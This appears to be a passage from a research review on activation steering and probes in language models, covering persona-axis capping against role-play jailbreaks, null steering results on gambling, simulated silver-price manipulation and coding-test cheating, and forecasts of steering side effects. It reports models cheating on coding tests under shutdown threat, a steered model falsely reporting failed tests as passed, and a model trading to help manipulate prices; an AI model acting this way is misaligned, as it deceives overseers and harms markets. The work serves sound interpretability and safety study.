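How harmful the answers are also depends much on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Projections near the assistant end were almost always followed by harmless behaviour, so the axis is better for confirming that the assistant is present than for identifying what has replaced it. A direction for preferences can strengthen a character's choices, but it doesn't show which character is making them.

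Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep the model in its assistant persona. They changed an activation only when its projection onto the axis fell below a threshold τ, adding just enough of the direction to raise the projection to τ. With a projection of 2 and a threshold of 5, for example, they would add 3 units. Doing this at several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. They chose the layers and the threshold using the same evaluations, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

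## Directions that can be read but do not control the behaviour

Gemma's preference direction predicted the model's choices, and intervening on it changed them. In three other projects, on gambling, market manipulation and cheating in coding tests, researchers found a direction they could read but that didn't control behaviour as they expected. Such failures are hard to interpret because the model may not use the representation, or the experimenter may have intervened in the wrong way, and the result looks the same in both cases.

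### Paper losses and realized losses

An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss when she sells them. Imas (2016) found that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one, a pattern known as the realization effect. One explanation is that people keep a paper loss in an open mental account, where a lucky gamble could still recover it. Selling closes the account, so the investor no longer sees the next gamble as a way to win the money back.

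In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett tested whether language models, like people, take more risk after paper losses and less after realized losses. They gave 25 models short stories about paper or realized gains and losses, then asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5, both as whole numbers. Large paper losses raised both numbers, as in people, but small paper losses lowered the wager. Larger realized losses raised the wager relative to small ones, which does not match the human pattern. The main analysis used separate baselines for paper and realized outcomes, so it never directly compared a paper loss with a realized loss of the same size, as a test of the human effect requires.

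They then looked for a representation of realization in Gemma 3 4B. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts, which differed in whether the outcome was still open (the paper version) or already closed (the realized version), and took the mean difference at layer 18 as the direction. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the realized version projected further along this direction than the paper version. The direction also worked, but less well, on 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision. The realized version projected further in 81% of those pairs, and the average gap between the versions was 137, compared with 413 on the other new pairs.

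Across individual prompts, wagers were on average 84 CHF larger for each standard deviation increase in the projection. Most of this association came from differences between the stories. For example, if casino stories both projected further along the direction and led to larger wagers, the projection would predict the wager even if the model did not use the projection. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount of money, the source of the prompt and similar features, the difference fell to 5 CHF and was no longer statistically significant.

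Comparing the two versions of the same story removes most of these differences. The gap in projection between the versions correlated only 0.07 with the gap in wager. If all 324 pairs gave usable answers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, so the projection gap could explain at most about 3% of the variation in the wager gap. This test can still miss an effect. If the model represents only whether a loss is realized, and the size of the projection gap is mostly noise, the projection gap won't predict the wager gap even if realization affects every wager.

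### Steering the wagers

Walsh and Barkett scaled the direction to length 1 and added multiples of it at the last token of each of 648 prompts. The table gives the average changes from the unsteered answers.

| Steering strength | Change in wager (CHF) | Change in risk preference (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 11.80 | 0.094 |
| 50 | 7.24 | 0.013 |
| 75 | 8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | 15.24 | −0.050 |
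| 150 | 12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero at every strength. Steering towards either "realized" or "paper" raised the average wager slightly, so sign symmetry fails. At a strength of 50, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the push is half the difference between the two average changes, (7.24 − 11.80)/2 = −2.3 CHF. The part that doesn't reverse is half their sum, 9.5 CHF. Most of the change is therefore the same for both signs, which is what we would expect if any disturbance raised the wagers a little. Steering with random vectors would test this explanation.

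The risk preferences look slightly more promising. They fell from 0.094 above the unsteered answers at −50 to 0.080 below at 150, as we would expect if realization reduced risk-taking. But the change is less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the steering results.

Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak push can't explain the failure, because even a weak push should have opposite effects when its sign changes. That is true of the underlying effect, but an experiment can detect a small reversal only if its measurements are precise. Wagers are a coarse measure, because a model may give the same round number until the push is large enough to make another number more likely. The log-probabilities of the possible wagers would reveal smaller shifts.

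The pushes were not negligible compared with natural differences between prompts. If the projections also use a direction of length 1, a push of strength 150 was about 109% of the gap between the paper and realized versions of the decision prompts, but the largest push in the negative direction was only 36% of that gap.

### What a positive control adds

A steering experiment needs a positive control, like the one laboratories use when they test blood for a virus. They also test a sample known to contain the virus, and if that sample comes back negative, the other negative results mean little. In a steering experiment, researchers can apply the direction to an outcome it should obviously change, or they can steer the outcome of interest with another direction that is known to work.

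Walsh and Barkett tried the first kind. They asked Gemma to label each of 648 scenarios as "REALIZED" or "PAPER" and compared the probabilities of the two labels. Steering at a strength of 100 raised the share labelled "REALIZED" from 14.0% to 19.8%, or about 38 more scenarios, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%, or about 13 fewer. Both changes were in the expected direction, so steering probably had some effect on the output.

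But even without steering, Gemma labelled most scenarios "PAPER" and was right only 52% of the time. If a model can hardly do a task, steering may fail to improve its answers even when the direction is a good one, so this task was a poor positive control. The test also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Walsh and Barkett treat the result only as a diagnostic check. Gemma may represent realization without using it, or the intervention may have been too weak to have much effect on anything.

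The results without steering pool 25 models, so it is also unclear whether Gemma 3 4B's wagers depend on realization. If they don't, we should not expect steering along any direction for realization to change them.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) give an example of the second kind of control in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles 3,000 times, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other. From these choices they estimated the model's preference for each gamble, then regressed the estimates on the model's activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector made the model choose the risky option more often in four standard gambles, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector computed from words about risk and safety had little effect.

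Zhu and colleagues steered every token, close to the end of the network, and chose the best layer using the same four gambles. These choices may somewhat overstate their effect, but it still shows that risk choices can be steered in a related model. The null result would be much more convincing if a vector fitted to Gemma 3 4B's own choices changed the model's wagers at layer 18 and the last token, while the realization direction did not.

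A control also needs a clear standard for passing. *SteerCheck* (2026) chose a language task as its positive control before seeing the confirmation data, and required steering to outperform three kinds of random direction. Three of its four tests passed, but none of them passed under a more conservative sensitivity analysis.

### Answers in the wrong format

Many steered answers failed to contain exactly two whole numbers. At a strength of −50, the failure rate was 49% for prompts written by Claude Sonnet, 32% for Grok's and 21% for GPT-5.4's, with 216 prompts in each group. Walsh and Barkett think that the wording of the prompts and the steering together cause these failures.

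Misformatted answers can distort the results in two ways. If Gemma leaves out the wager and gives only a risk preference of 4, a program that extracts the numbers may record a wager of 4 CHF. Excluding misformatted answers avoids this error but may hide a real effect. If the model stops following the format on the prompts that steering affects most, the remaining answers will come from prompts on which steering did little.

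The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers with exactly two numbers. At −50, the average wager still rose, by 7 CHF, and the median change was still zero. Extraction errors are therefore an unlikely explanation for the null result, but this analysis can't show what the excluded answers would have been. Scoring the probability of each permitted answer, as they did for the labels, would avoid both problems.

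### A simulated silver trader

Steering can also have the opposite effect from the one predicted. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, a working manuscript, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation built from the transcripts of a price-fixing lawsuit. In each run, a UBS trader sent the model 58 messages, including six requests to help push the price of silver.

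Margolin varied the wording around these requests. In the neutral wording, the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" Loss framing added "If it stays up here, we're both underwater", and blame framing also made the model responsible for fixing this. Gain framing instead mentioned a shared profit, and credit framing also made the model responsible for it. A request counted as successful if the model traded in the direction that UBS wanted, whatever its reasons. The success rate was 5% with neutral wording, 25% with loss, 33% with blame, 10% with gain and 18% with credit. Across the four framings, 48 of the 52 successes came at the first two requests.

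Margolin computed a direction for loss framing at layer 12 by subtracting the activation after a neutral request from the activation after a loss-framed request at the same point in the conversation. The prediction, written before the test, was that adding this direction would make the model more likely to go along with UBS. Instead, adding it lowered the probability by 6.4 percentage points compared with random directions, and subtracting it from runs with loss framing raised the probability by 9.2 points. The direction therefore had sign symmetry, but both effects were the opposite of those predicted. Framed conversations also remained distinguishable from neutral ones at layer 12 until the last trading day, long after the model had mostly stopped going along.

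### Whether conversation history explains the reversal

Margolin also replayed saved conversations and separately changed the framing of the earlier messages and of the latest request. The table shows the probability that the model's next order would favour UBS. This probability was 18.3% when the wording was neutral throughout.

| Framing | Only the latest request framed | Only the earlier conversation framed | Both framed |
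|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 29.7% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Blame | 26.6% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| Gain | 24.6% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Credit | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.3% |

The earlier conversation, which includes the model's own replies, had a larger effect than the latest request in every case. When Margolin replaced all the model's chat replies with scripted ones that agreed with UBS, the probability rose by 14.6 points. Adding the difference in activations that such replies produce changed the probability by at most 0.7 points. From this, Margolin concludes that framing works through what builds up in the conversation, not through one direction at the moment of decision.

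This can explain why steering at a single moment has less effect than a whole framed conversation, but not why the effect reversed. Loss framing in only the latest request raised the probability by 11 points, while adding the activation difference that such a request produces lowered it.

The choice of layer may be part of the reason. In a later exploratory test, Margolin added the activation difference left by blame framing at layer 16, and the probability at the first two requests rose from 36% to 50%, about the same increase as the blame wording had produced. Layer 16 was chosen from a sweep of 20 layers, so the result needs confirming. Over whole conversations, the same intervention produced success at 13% of requests, compared with 33% for the blame wording and 5% for neutral wording.

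The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of behaviour. Margolin reads them after a fixed line of neutral reasoning, where they are about 41% for gain framing and 46% for loss framing. In the actual runs, the model complied with 10% of gain-framed requests and 25% of loss-framed ones. The steering tests at layer 12 used only the probabilities, so they may not show what the model would have done after writing its own reasoning.

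### States that cause both refusal and compliance

In another set of experiments, Margolin had the model read lists of phrases about loss, blame, gain or credit and computed how each list changed the model's activations. Margolin then added these changes at layer 22, at twice their natural size, either throughout five whole runs or only when UBS made one direct request. The changes were almost perpendicular to those caused by UBS's messages, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.05, so adding them does not test the framing direction.

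| Injected state | Whole runs: refused in words | Whole runs: traded UBS's way | One direct request: traded UBS's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Random direction | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Blame | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Gain | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Credit | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 10 |

The loss and blame states made the model refuse every request when they were active throughout the conversation, but when they were active only for the direct request, it complied almost every time. A plausible explanation is that a model with the state active from the beginning writes suspicious replies, which stay in the conversation history and keep its later decisions consistent with them.

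Another result supports this explanation. When Margolin added the loss and blame states only at the first two requests of saved neutral conversations, the share of replies that complied with the request rose from 30% to 55–57%. At the same requests in the whole runs, the model refused in words. One could test the explanation directly by keeping a transcript full of refusals and switching the state off. If the model still refused, the transcript alone would be enough to cause the refusals.

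Margolin also trained a readout to predict from the activations whether the model would comply. It had an AUROC of 0.93, but a predictor that used the framing, the date and the model's earlier behaviour instead of the activations reached 0.90. Margolin then steered the model away from complying with the direct request. The readout no longer flagged any of the four injected states, but the model still complied in 94% of replies with the loss state and 96% with the blame state. Steering shifts a linear readout's score directly, whatever the later layers do, so a lower score after steering is not evidence that the behaviour has changed.

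Most of these findings rest on one fairly small model, run at 4-bit precision, with five to ten runs per condition. The activations came from replays at higher precision. Margolin chose layer 22 after seeing the sweep results. Random vectors sometimes moved the probability by as much as 20 points. The framing effect didn't replicate in a second model, Ministral 3 14B, which complied with 27% of requests with neutral wording and 13% to 33% with the four framings. None of these differences was statistically significant.

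### A probe for cheating

The third case is *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a report posted on the forum LessWrong. It carries an automated rejection notice citing the forum's rule against text written with the help of language models, so it deserves less weight than the other studies. The author told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could cheat, for example by setting a variable that marked the solution as verified.

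Steering towards "calm and confident" raised the cheating rate in this scenario from 26% to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%. The author then trained a probe on the model's answers to predict cheating and subtracted its direction from every token at layer 20. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus judged the same answers. Each cell gives the cheating rate before and after the subtraction.

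| Condition | Judged by Sonnet | Judged by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the solution as verified, no emotion steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| The same, steered towards calm and confident | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Copying a stored answer, steered towards calm and confident | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero with Sonnet as the judge and −9 points with Opus. The author estimates that, with 30 to 50 answers per condition, each comparison is uncertain by about 20 to 25 points. The judges' disagreement is a bigger problem, since one labelled 80% of the answers in the first row as cheating and the other labelled 33%. The data are evidence against a large effect in every condition, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

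It is also unclear how well the probe detects cheating. The report's AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 is for a different set of probes, trained on the last token of the prompt. When the author tested those probes on conditions left out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance. They had mostly learned to recognise the condition, which helped predict cheating in training because some conditions led to more of it than others. The probe used for steering would need the same test.

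The report includes a useful positive control, another direction that the author computed from stories about AI agents who did or did not have permission for their actions. In the scenario where it worked best, subtracting this direction lowered cheating from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised cheating to 72%. The author infers that adding directions works and that subtracting a probe's direction doesn't. But subtracting the permission direction did work, and that direction differed from the probe's in how it was found and at which layer it was applied (17 instead of 20). Either difference could explain why subtracting the permission direction worked when subtracting the probe's didn't.

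### Separating the explanations

Sadeghi and Becker, and Shafran and Geva, found that trained probes often make weak steering vectors. This may explain why the cheating probe failed, but it can't explain the other two cases, where the researchers used mean differences. Mean differences can also steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. The mean difference separated the cases best but steered the model poorly, with a success score of 0.156, while the average of four separate probes reached 0.530.

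There are at least four other explanations, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction only accompanies the behaviour | Change the features that the probe reads but the output doesn't depend on | The probe's reading changes and the behaviour doesn't |
| The intervention is at the wrong layer or token | Copy the whole activation from a run with the behaviour into one without it | Copying has no effect at the place tested but works elsewhere |
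| Other pathways carry the same information | Remove the direction, fit a new probe and repeat, at several layers | The behaviour changes only after several removals |
| The push is too weak | Raise the strength, with random directions of the same size for comparison | The behaviour changes before random directions change it equally |

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran the first test on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random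 ones. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading. On statements not used for the rankings, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

A probe for cheating can also detect that the model is making a decision, rather than which decision it makes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for passages in which Qwen3.5-27B decided to cheat and another for passages in which it declined, each relative to the rest of its reasoning. The two directions had a cosine of 0.35, although they represent opposite choices. Meek and colleagues suggest that both contain a component for finishing the task. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part, and report that limiting the projection onto the resulting direction reduced cheating.

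*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests the choice of layer and token by replacing the activation there with the one the model produces in the target condition. Walsh and Barkett could copy the activation at layer 18 and the last token from a story with a realized loss into the version with a paper loss. If the two stories normally led to different wagers but the copy left the wager unchanged, adding the natural difference along any single direction there would probably not work either. The information might have to be added at the words that describe the loss, or at another layer.

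Removing the direction that the cheating probe reads need not change the model's behaviour, because the model may have other copies of the information. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction that steered Gemma's choices, nearly all of its choices stayed the same. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that a probe could read and measured how much the model's performance changed. The removal must also be selective. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reduced cheating by removing directions that could be read before the model answered, but ordinary failures became more common, so part of the reduction may have come from general damage to the model.

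A push along a direction can be too weak if its strength isn't scaled to the model's activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a push of fixed strength had no effect at all in two of seven runs. When the strength was a multiple of each model's average activation length, all seven runs showed some change, but the changes were small and didn't vary consistently with the strength.

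Steering with a strength equal to the natural difference may not be enough to change behaviour. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, computed a direction for "this task is going badly" from everyday stories that contained no cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the projection onto this direction rose by about 2% of the activation's length in the ten turns before the model cheated. The strengths that changed behaviour most clearly were about ten times as large. On one impossible coding task, subtracting the direction at 25% of the activation's length lowered the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. On another, adding it at the same strength raised the rate from 41% to 87%. The strengths that Walsh and Barkett used were similar to the natural difference, so they too could have been too low.

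Raising the strength can cause other errors. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the subtraction to 50%, the cheating rate fell to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer treated failed tests as failures.

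## Forecasting which behaviours will steer and what else will change

In the gambling, silver-trading and cheating experiments, researchers had to try steering to find out that it didn't work as expected. A forecast would save that effort and help identify the conditions under which a linear-direction account holds. It should also cover side effects, because steering that changes the target behaviour can change many others.

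### Slopes for single prompts

We can fit Braun's straight line to a single prompt instead of an average. The slope is that prompt's steerability, or how much each unit of steering adds to the margin. The margin is the log-odds of the matching answer against the other one.

If six prompts have a slope of +1 and four have a slope of −0.5, the average slope is (6 × 1 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = +0.4. A plot of their average margins looks exactly like the plot for ten prompts that each have a slope of 0.4. But if every margin starts at 0, a steering strength of 2 raises the probability of the matching answer from 50% to 88% on the six prompts and lowers it to 27% on the other four, where stronger steering would lower it further. With equal slopes, a strength of 2 would raise the probability to 69% on all ten.

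Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that real steering vectors often behave like the mixed case. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, mean differences moved a substantial share of prompts away from the target behaviour. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' tendency to favour particular answers, such as "Yes" over "No", even when the training data contained both equally often.

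This kind of bias could produce our ten slopes. Suppose each unit of steering adds 0.25 to the margin through the intended behaviour and 0.75 to the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The slope is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 where "Yes" is the matching answer, and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 where "No" is. Steering has the same two effects on every prompt, so a negative slope on some prompts doesn't prove that the direction has a different meaning there. Researchers can check for this bias by reporting slopes separately for "Yes"-matching and "No"-matching questions.

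Later work confirmed that reversals are common. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 new ones to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also reverse about half of the answers, so steering essentially failed for the least reliable behaviour.

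They also computed the vectors in seven ways, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. No method was clearly better, and each moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. Vectors that different methods produced for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because vectors computed by one method from different samples of 200 or more questions were almost identical.

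Vectors this different can still steer about equally well. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that changes the behaviour, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.09. Behaviours that steered well with one method tended to steer well with the others, and Tan and colleagues had found similar agreement between their two models. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its questions than on how researchers compute the vector.

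### Geometric predictors of reliability

Braun and colleagues then looked for properties of the training activations that predict reliability. Each training question gives one activation with the matching answer and one with the other answer. If Δᵢ is the difference between them for question i, the steering vector s is the average of all n differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the differences and s:

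agreement = (1/n) × Σ cos(Δᵢ, s)

Suppose the differences for politeness are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and those for caution are (1, 3) and (1, −3). All four have the same length. The steering vector for politeness is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each politeness difference. The steering vector for caution is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with each caution difference.

The other predictor is how well the two classes of activation separate along s. Braun and colleagues project the activations onto s and compute the discriminability index

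d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the two classes and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. For bell-shaped classes, a random activation with the matching answer then projects further than a random one without it only 76% of the time.

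Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and better separation each correlated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Braun's thesis reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant. For the six most steerable behaviours, the differences pointed in much the same direction as s. For the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to s.

Agreement correlates with effect size partly because these experiments add s at its full length, and s is shorter when the differences disagree. In the example, the push for politeness is three times as long as the push for caution. The correlation between agreement and reversals is more informative, because lengthening a push doesn't change the sign of a linear response.

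Agreement and separation also correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence. A behaviour with poor separation along s may still have a linear representation, because the classes may separate well along another direction, as they often do for a trained probe. All the results come from one model and multiple-choice questions, and Braun and colleagues did not test a cut-off on new behaviours. Their measures identify risk factors for unreliable steering, but nobody yet knows how often they would correctly predict a new case.

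### Predicting success from the output matrix

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, from April 2026, predicts steerability with the logit lens, which Hwang and colleagues used to follow choices through the network. Its test prompts have one-token answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia" for a country's continent. At each layer, the method measures the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. A concept's score is its highest share at any layer.

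The reasoning is that the output step, C, is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector d to an activation h gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If C(d) gives the target token a high value, steering should make that token more likely. This approximation ignores the layers between the steered layer and the output, so it is most plausible when steering is applied late in the network.

The experiments covered 24 concepts, all with two possible answers and the same style of prompt. In five models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability that steering produced. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and don't steer at all. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. These figures are based on 9 to 14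 concepts per model.

The paper suggests that steering will fail if the score is below 0.05 and will probably work if it is above 0.1. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the 12 concepts that scored below 0.1 gained more than 2.4 percentage points. The 12 that scored above 0.1 gained between 0.6 and 19.8 points, and five of them gained less than 4. A low score therefore predicts weak steering fairly reliably, but a high score is much less reliable evidence that steering will work.

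Gemma-2-2B was one of the models used to set these thresholds, so this is not a test on unseen cases. The paper comes closest to such a test when it uses one model's scores to predict steering in another. Gemma's scores had rank correlations of 0.85 with the steering effects in Qwen-7B and 0.88 with those in Llama-8B. However, the concepts were the same across models, and the paper gives no success rate for concepts left out when setting the thresholds. The method also depends on comparing similar tasks. Across the paper's more varied tasks, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

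The score can miss cases where steering has little effect. The model often correctly said whether a number was odd or even, but the steering vector ranked more than 13,000 tokens above "odd", and steering had almost no effect. For "he" and "she", the paper reports a gain of only 1.2 points and attributes this to the target's starting probability of about 40%. But that probability leaves plenty of room to rise, and an appendix gives the gain for the same concept as 15.1 points.

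The same score can help choose which layer to steer. On five tasks in Gemma-2-2B, it found the best layer or one almost as good, if the last layer was excluded. But always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved at least 79% of the best effect on every task, so the score improved little on that simple rule. The score was a better guide to choosing a layer than the accuracy of a trained probe, which classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

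In all four transformers used for the layer comparison, the logit-lens score stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the network, but Gemma's preference direction steered choices best well before the middle. The score may work only when the steering vector supplies the answer token fairly directly. It could miss a vector that changes how the model evaluates its options if later layers still have to turn that evaluation into an answer.

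### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

A vector that reliably changes its target may also change other things. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes for 67 behaviours, such as using analogies, showing empathy, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests. The models tested were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

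For each behaviour, they computed a mean difference from about 50 pairs of prompts and found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They then steered the model on 96 prompts at five strengths within this range, sampling four answers per prompt at each strength. That makes 1,920 answers for each behaviour and about 128,000 for each model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

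For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings. The average slope over prompts, M_ij, measures how steering behaviour i changes behaviour j, and all these averages together form the cross-effect matrix. To test whether an entry differs from zero, they computed

t_ij = M_ij / (σ_ij / √P)

where σ_ij is the standard deviation of the slopes and P is the number of prompts. With an average slope of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and 96 prompts, t is about 3.3. Each model had more than 3,000 pairs to test, so a 5% threshold would give over 150 false positives even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

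The analysis of side effects included only vectors that reliably changed their own target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects of these vectors were significant, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised ratings for initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, though this control covered six combinations.

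Ong and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the prediction that steering one behaviour leaves the others unchanged. Some behaviours are linked by definition, since an answer full of examples can't also be minimal, but this doesn't explain most of the side effects. Pairs of behaviours that excluded each other in ordinary answers were no more common among the significant side effects than among all pairs.

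Many of the side effects are better understood as one general change in how much the model elaborates than as dozens of separate changes. One pattern, a shift between terse and elaborate answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. In ratings of unsteered answers, the main pattern accounts for only 9–10% of the variance, so the rating scales alone don't produce this result.

### How far to trust the matrix

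Ong and colleagues recomputed the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86 in the three models. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same sign in the other half. A second language model, from another family, gave similar ratings.

The rating model's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's ratings, and the two sets of ratings reached the required rank correlation of 0.70 on only four behaviours, which included empathy but not initiative. The matrix reproducibly records what the rating model detects, but some of its labels may not match a human reader's judgement.

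The ratings also support a limited version of the straight-line prediction. A test for curvature rejected a straight line for 12–23% of the fits, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fits only slightly. This finding is limited to steering strengths that left the text coherent, and to ratings rather than log-odds.

Each entry in the matrix is an average over prompts. If steering makes half of the answers more cautious and the other half less cautious by the same amount, the average slope is zero and the test shows no side effect. The matrix can therefore miss the reversals that Tan and colleagues found. Publishing the share of negative slopes next to each average would reveal them.

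### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

Researchers sometimes check for side effects by computing the cosine between two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors change similar behaviours. In the cross-effect matrix, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%. Ong and colleagues also cite *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the 2025 comparison of many behaviours, as evidence that vector similarity is a poor guide to what steering will do. A low cosine with the refusal direction didn't predict a smaller effect on refusal, so it doesn't ensure safety either.

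Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and the cosine between their directions can't capture this because it is symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

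This asymmetry rules out accounts in which the same vector both reads and steers a behaviour, but not linear accounts that use a separate vector for each role. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers read these behaviours with weights (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Every step is linear, and the cosine between the steering vectors is zero.

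### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecast uses separate vectors in this way. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model and trained a linear probe r_j to predict the rating for each behaviour j. The probes read activations four or five layers after the layer where they would steer. From the same answers, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast for steering along v_i is

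forecast for behaviour j = (W v_i) · r_j

For example, suppose v_i is (1, 0), W turns it into (1, 0.5), and the probe's weights are (−0.2, 0.8). The forecast is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the behaviour should increase. Applying the probe directly to the steering vector would give −0.2, forecasting a decrease.

They tested the method on steering vectors whose measured side effects they had left out. The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects. The last three rows are for comparison only, because their forecasts need steering experiments.

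| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after evening out the variance of activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect of other vectors on each behaviour | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
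| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does better than the other methods that need no steering, but is still far below the limit. The table includes only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised well. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27, and a simpler method beat it in both Gemma models.

A practitioner may mostly want to know whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the 10% of effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The ordinary cosine was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases on its own top 10%, which was not significantly different from the forecast in any of the models. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it can cover more behaviours, since it needs only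 a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas the cosine needs a working steering vector for it.

The forecast is worse at finding the largest side effects. Its predictions of the five behaviours that would change most were right 25–34% of the time, while naming the behaviours that other vectors had changed most was right 42–54% of the time. Some behaviours seem to change easily whatever the researchers steer, and the size of an effect depends more on the affected behaviour than on the steered one.

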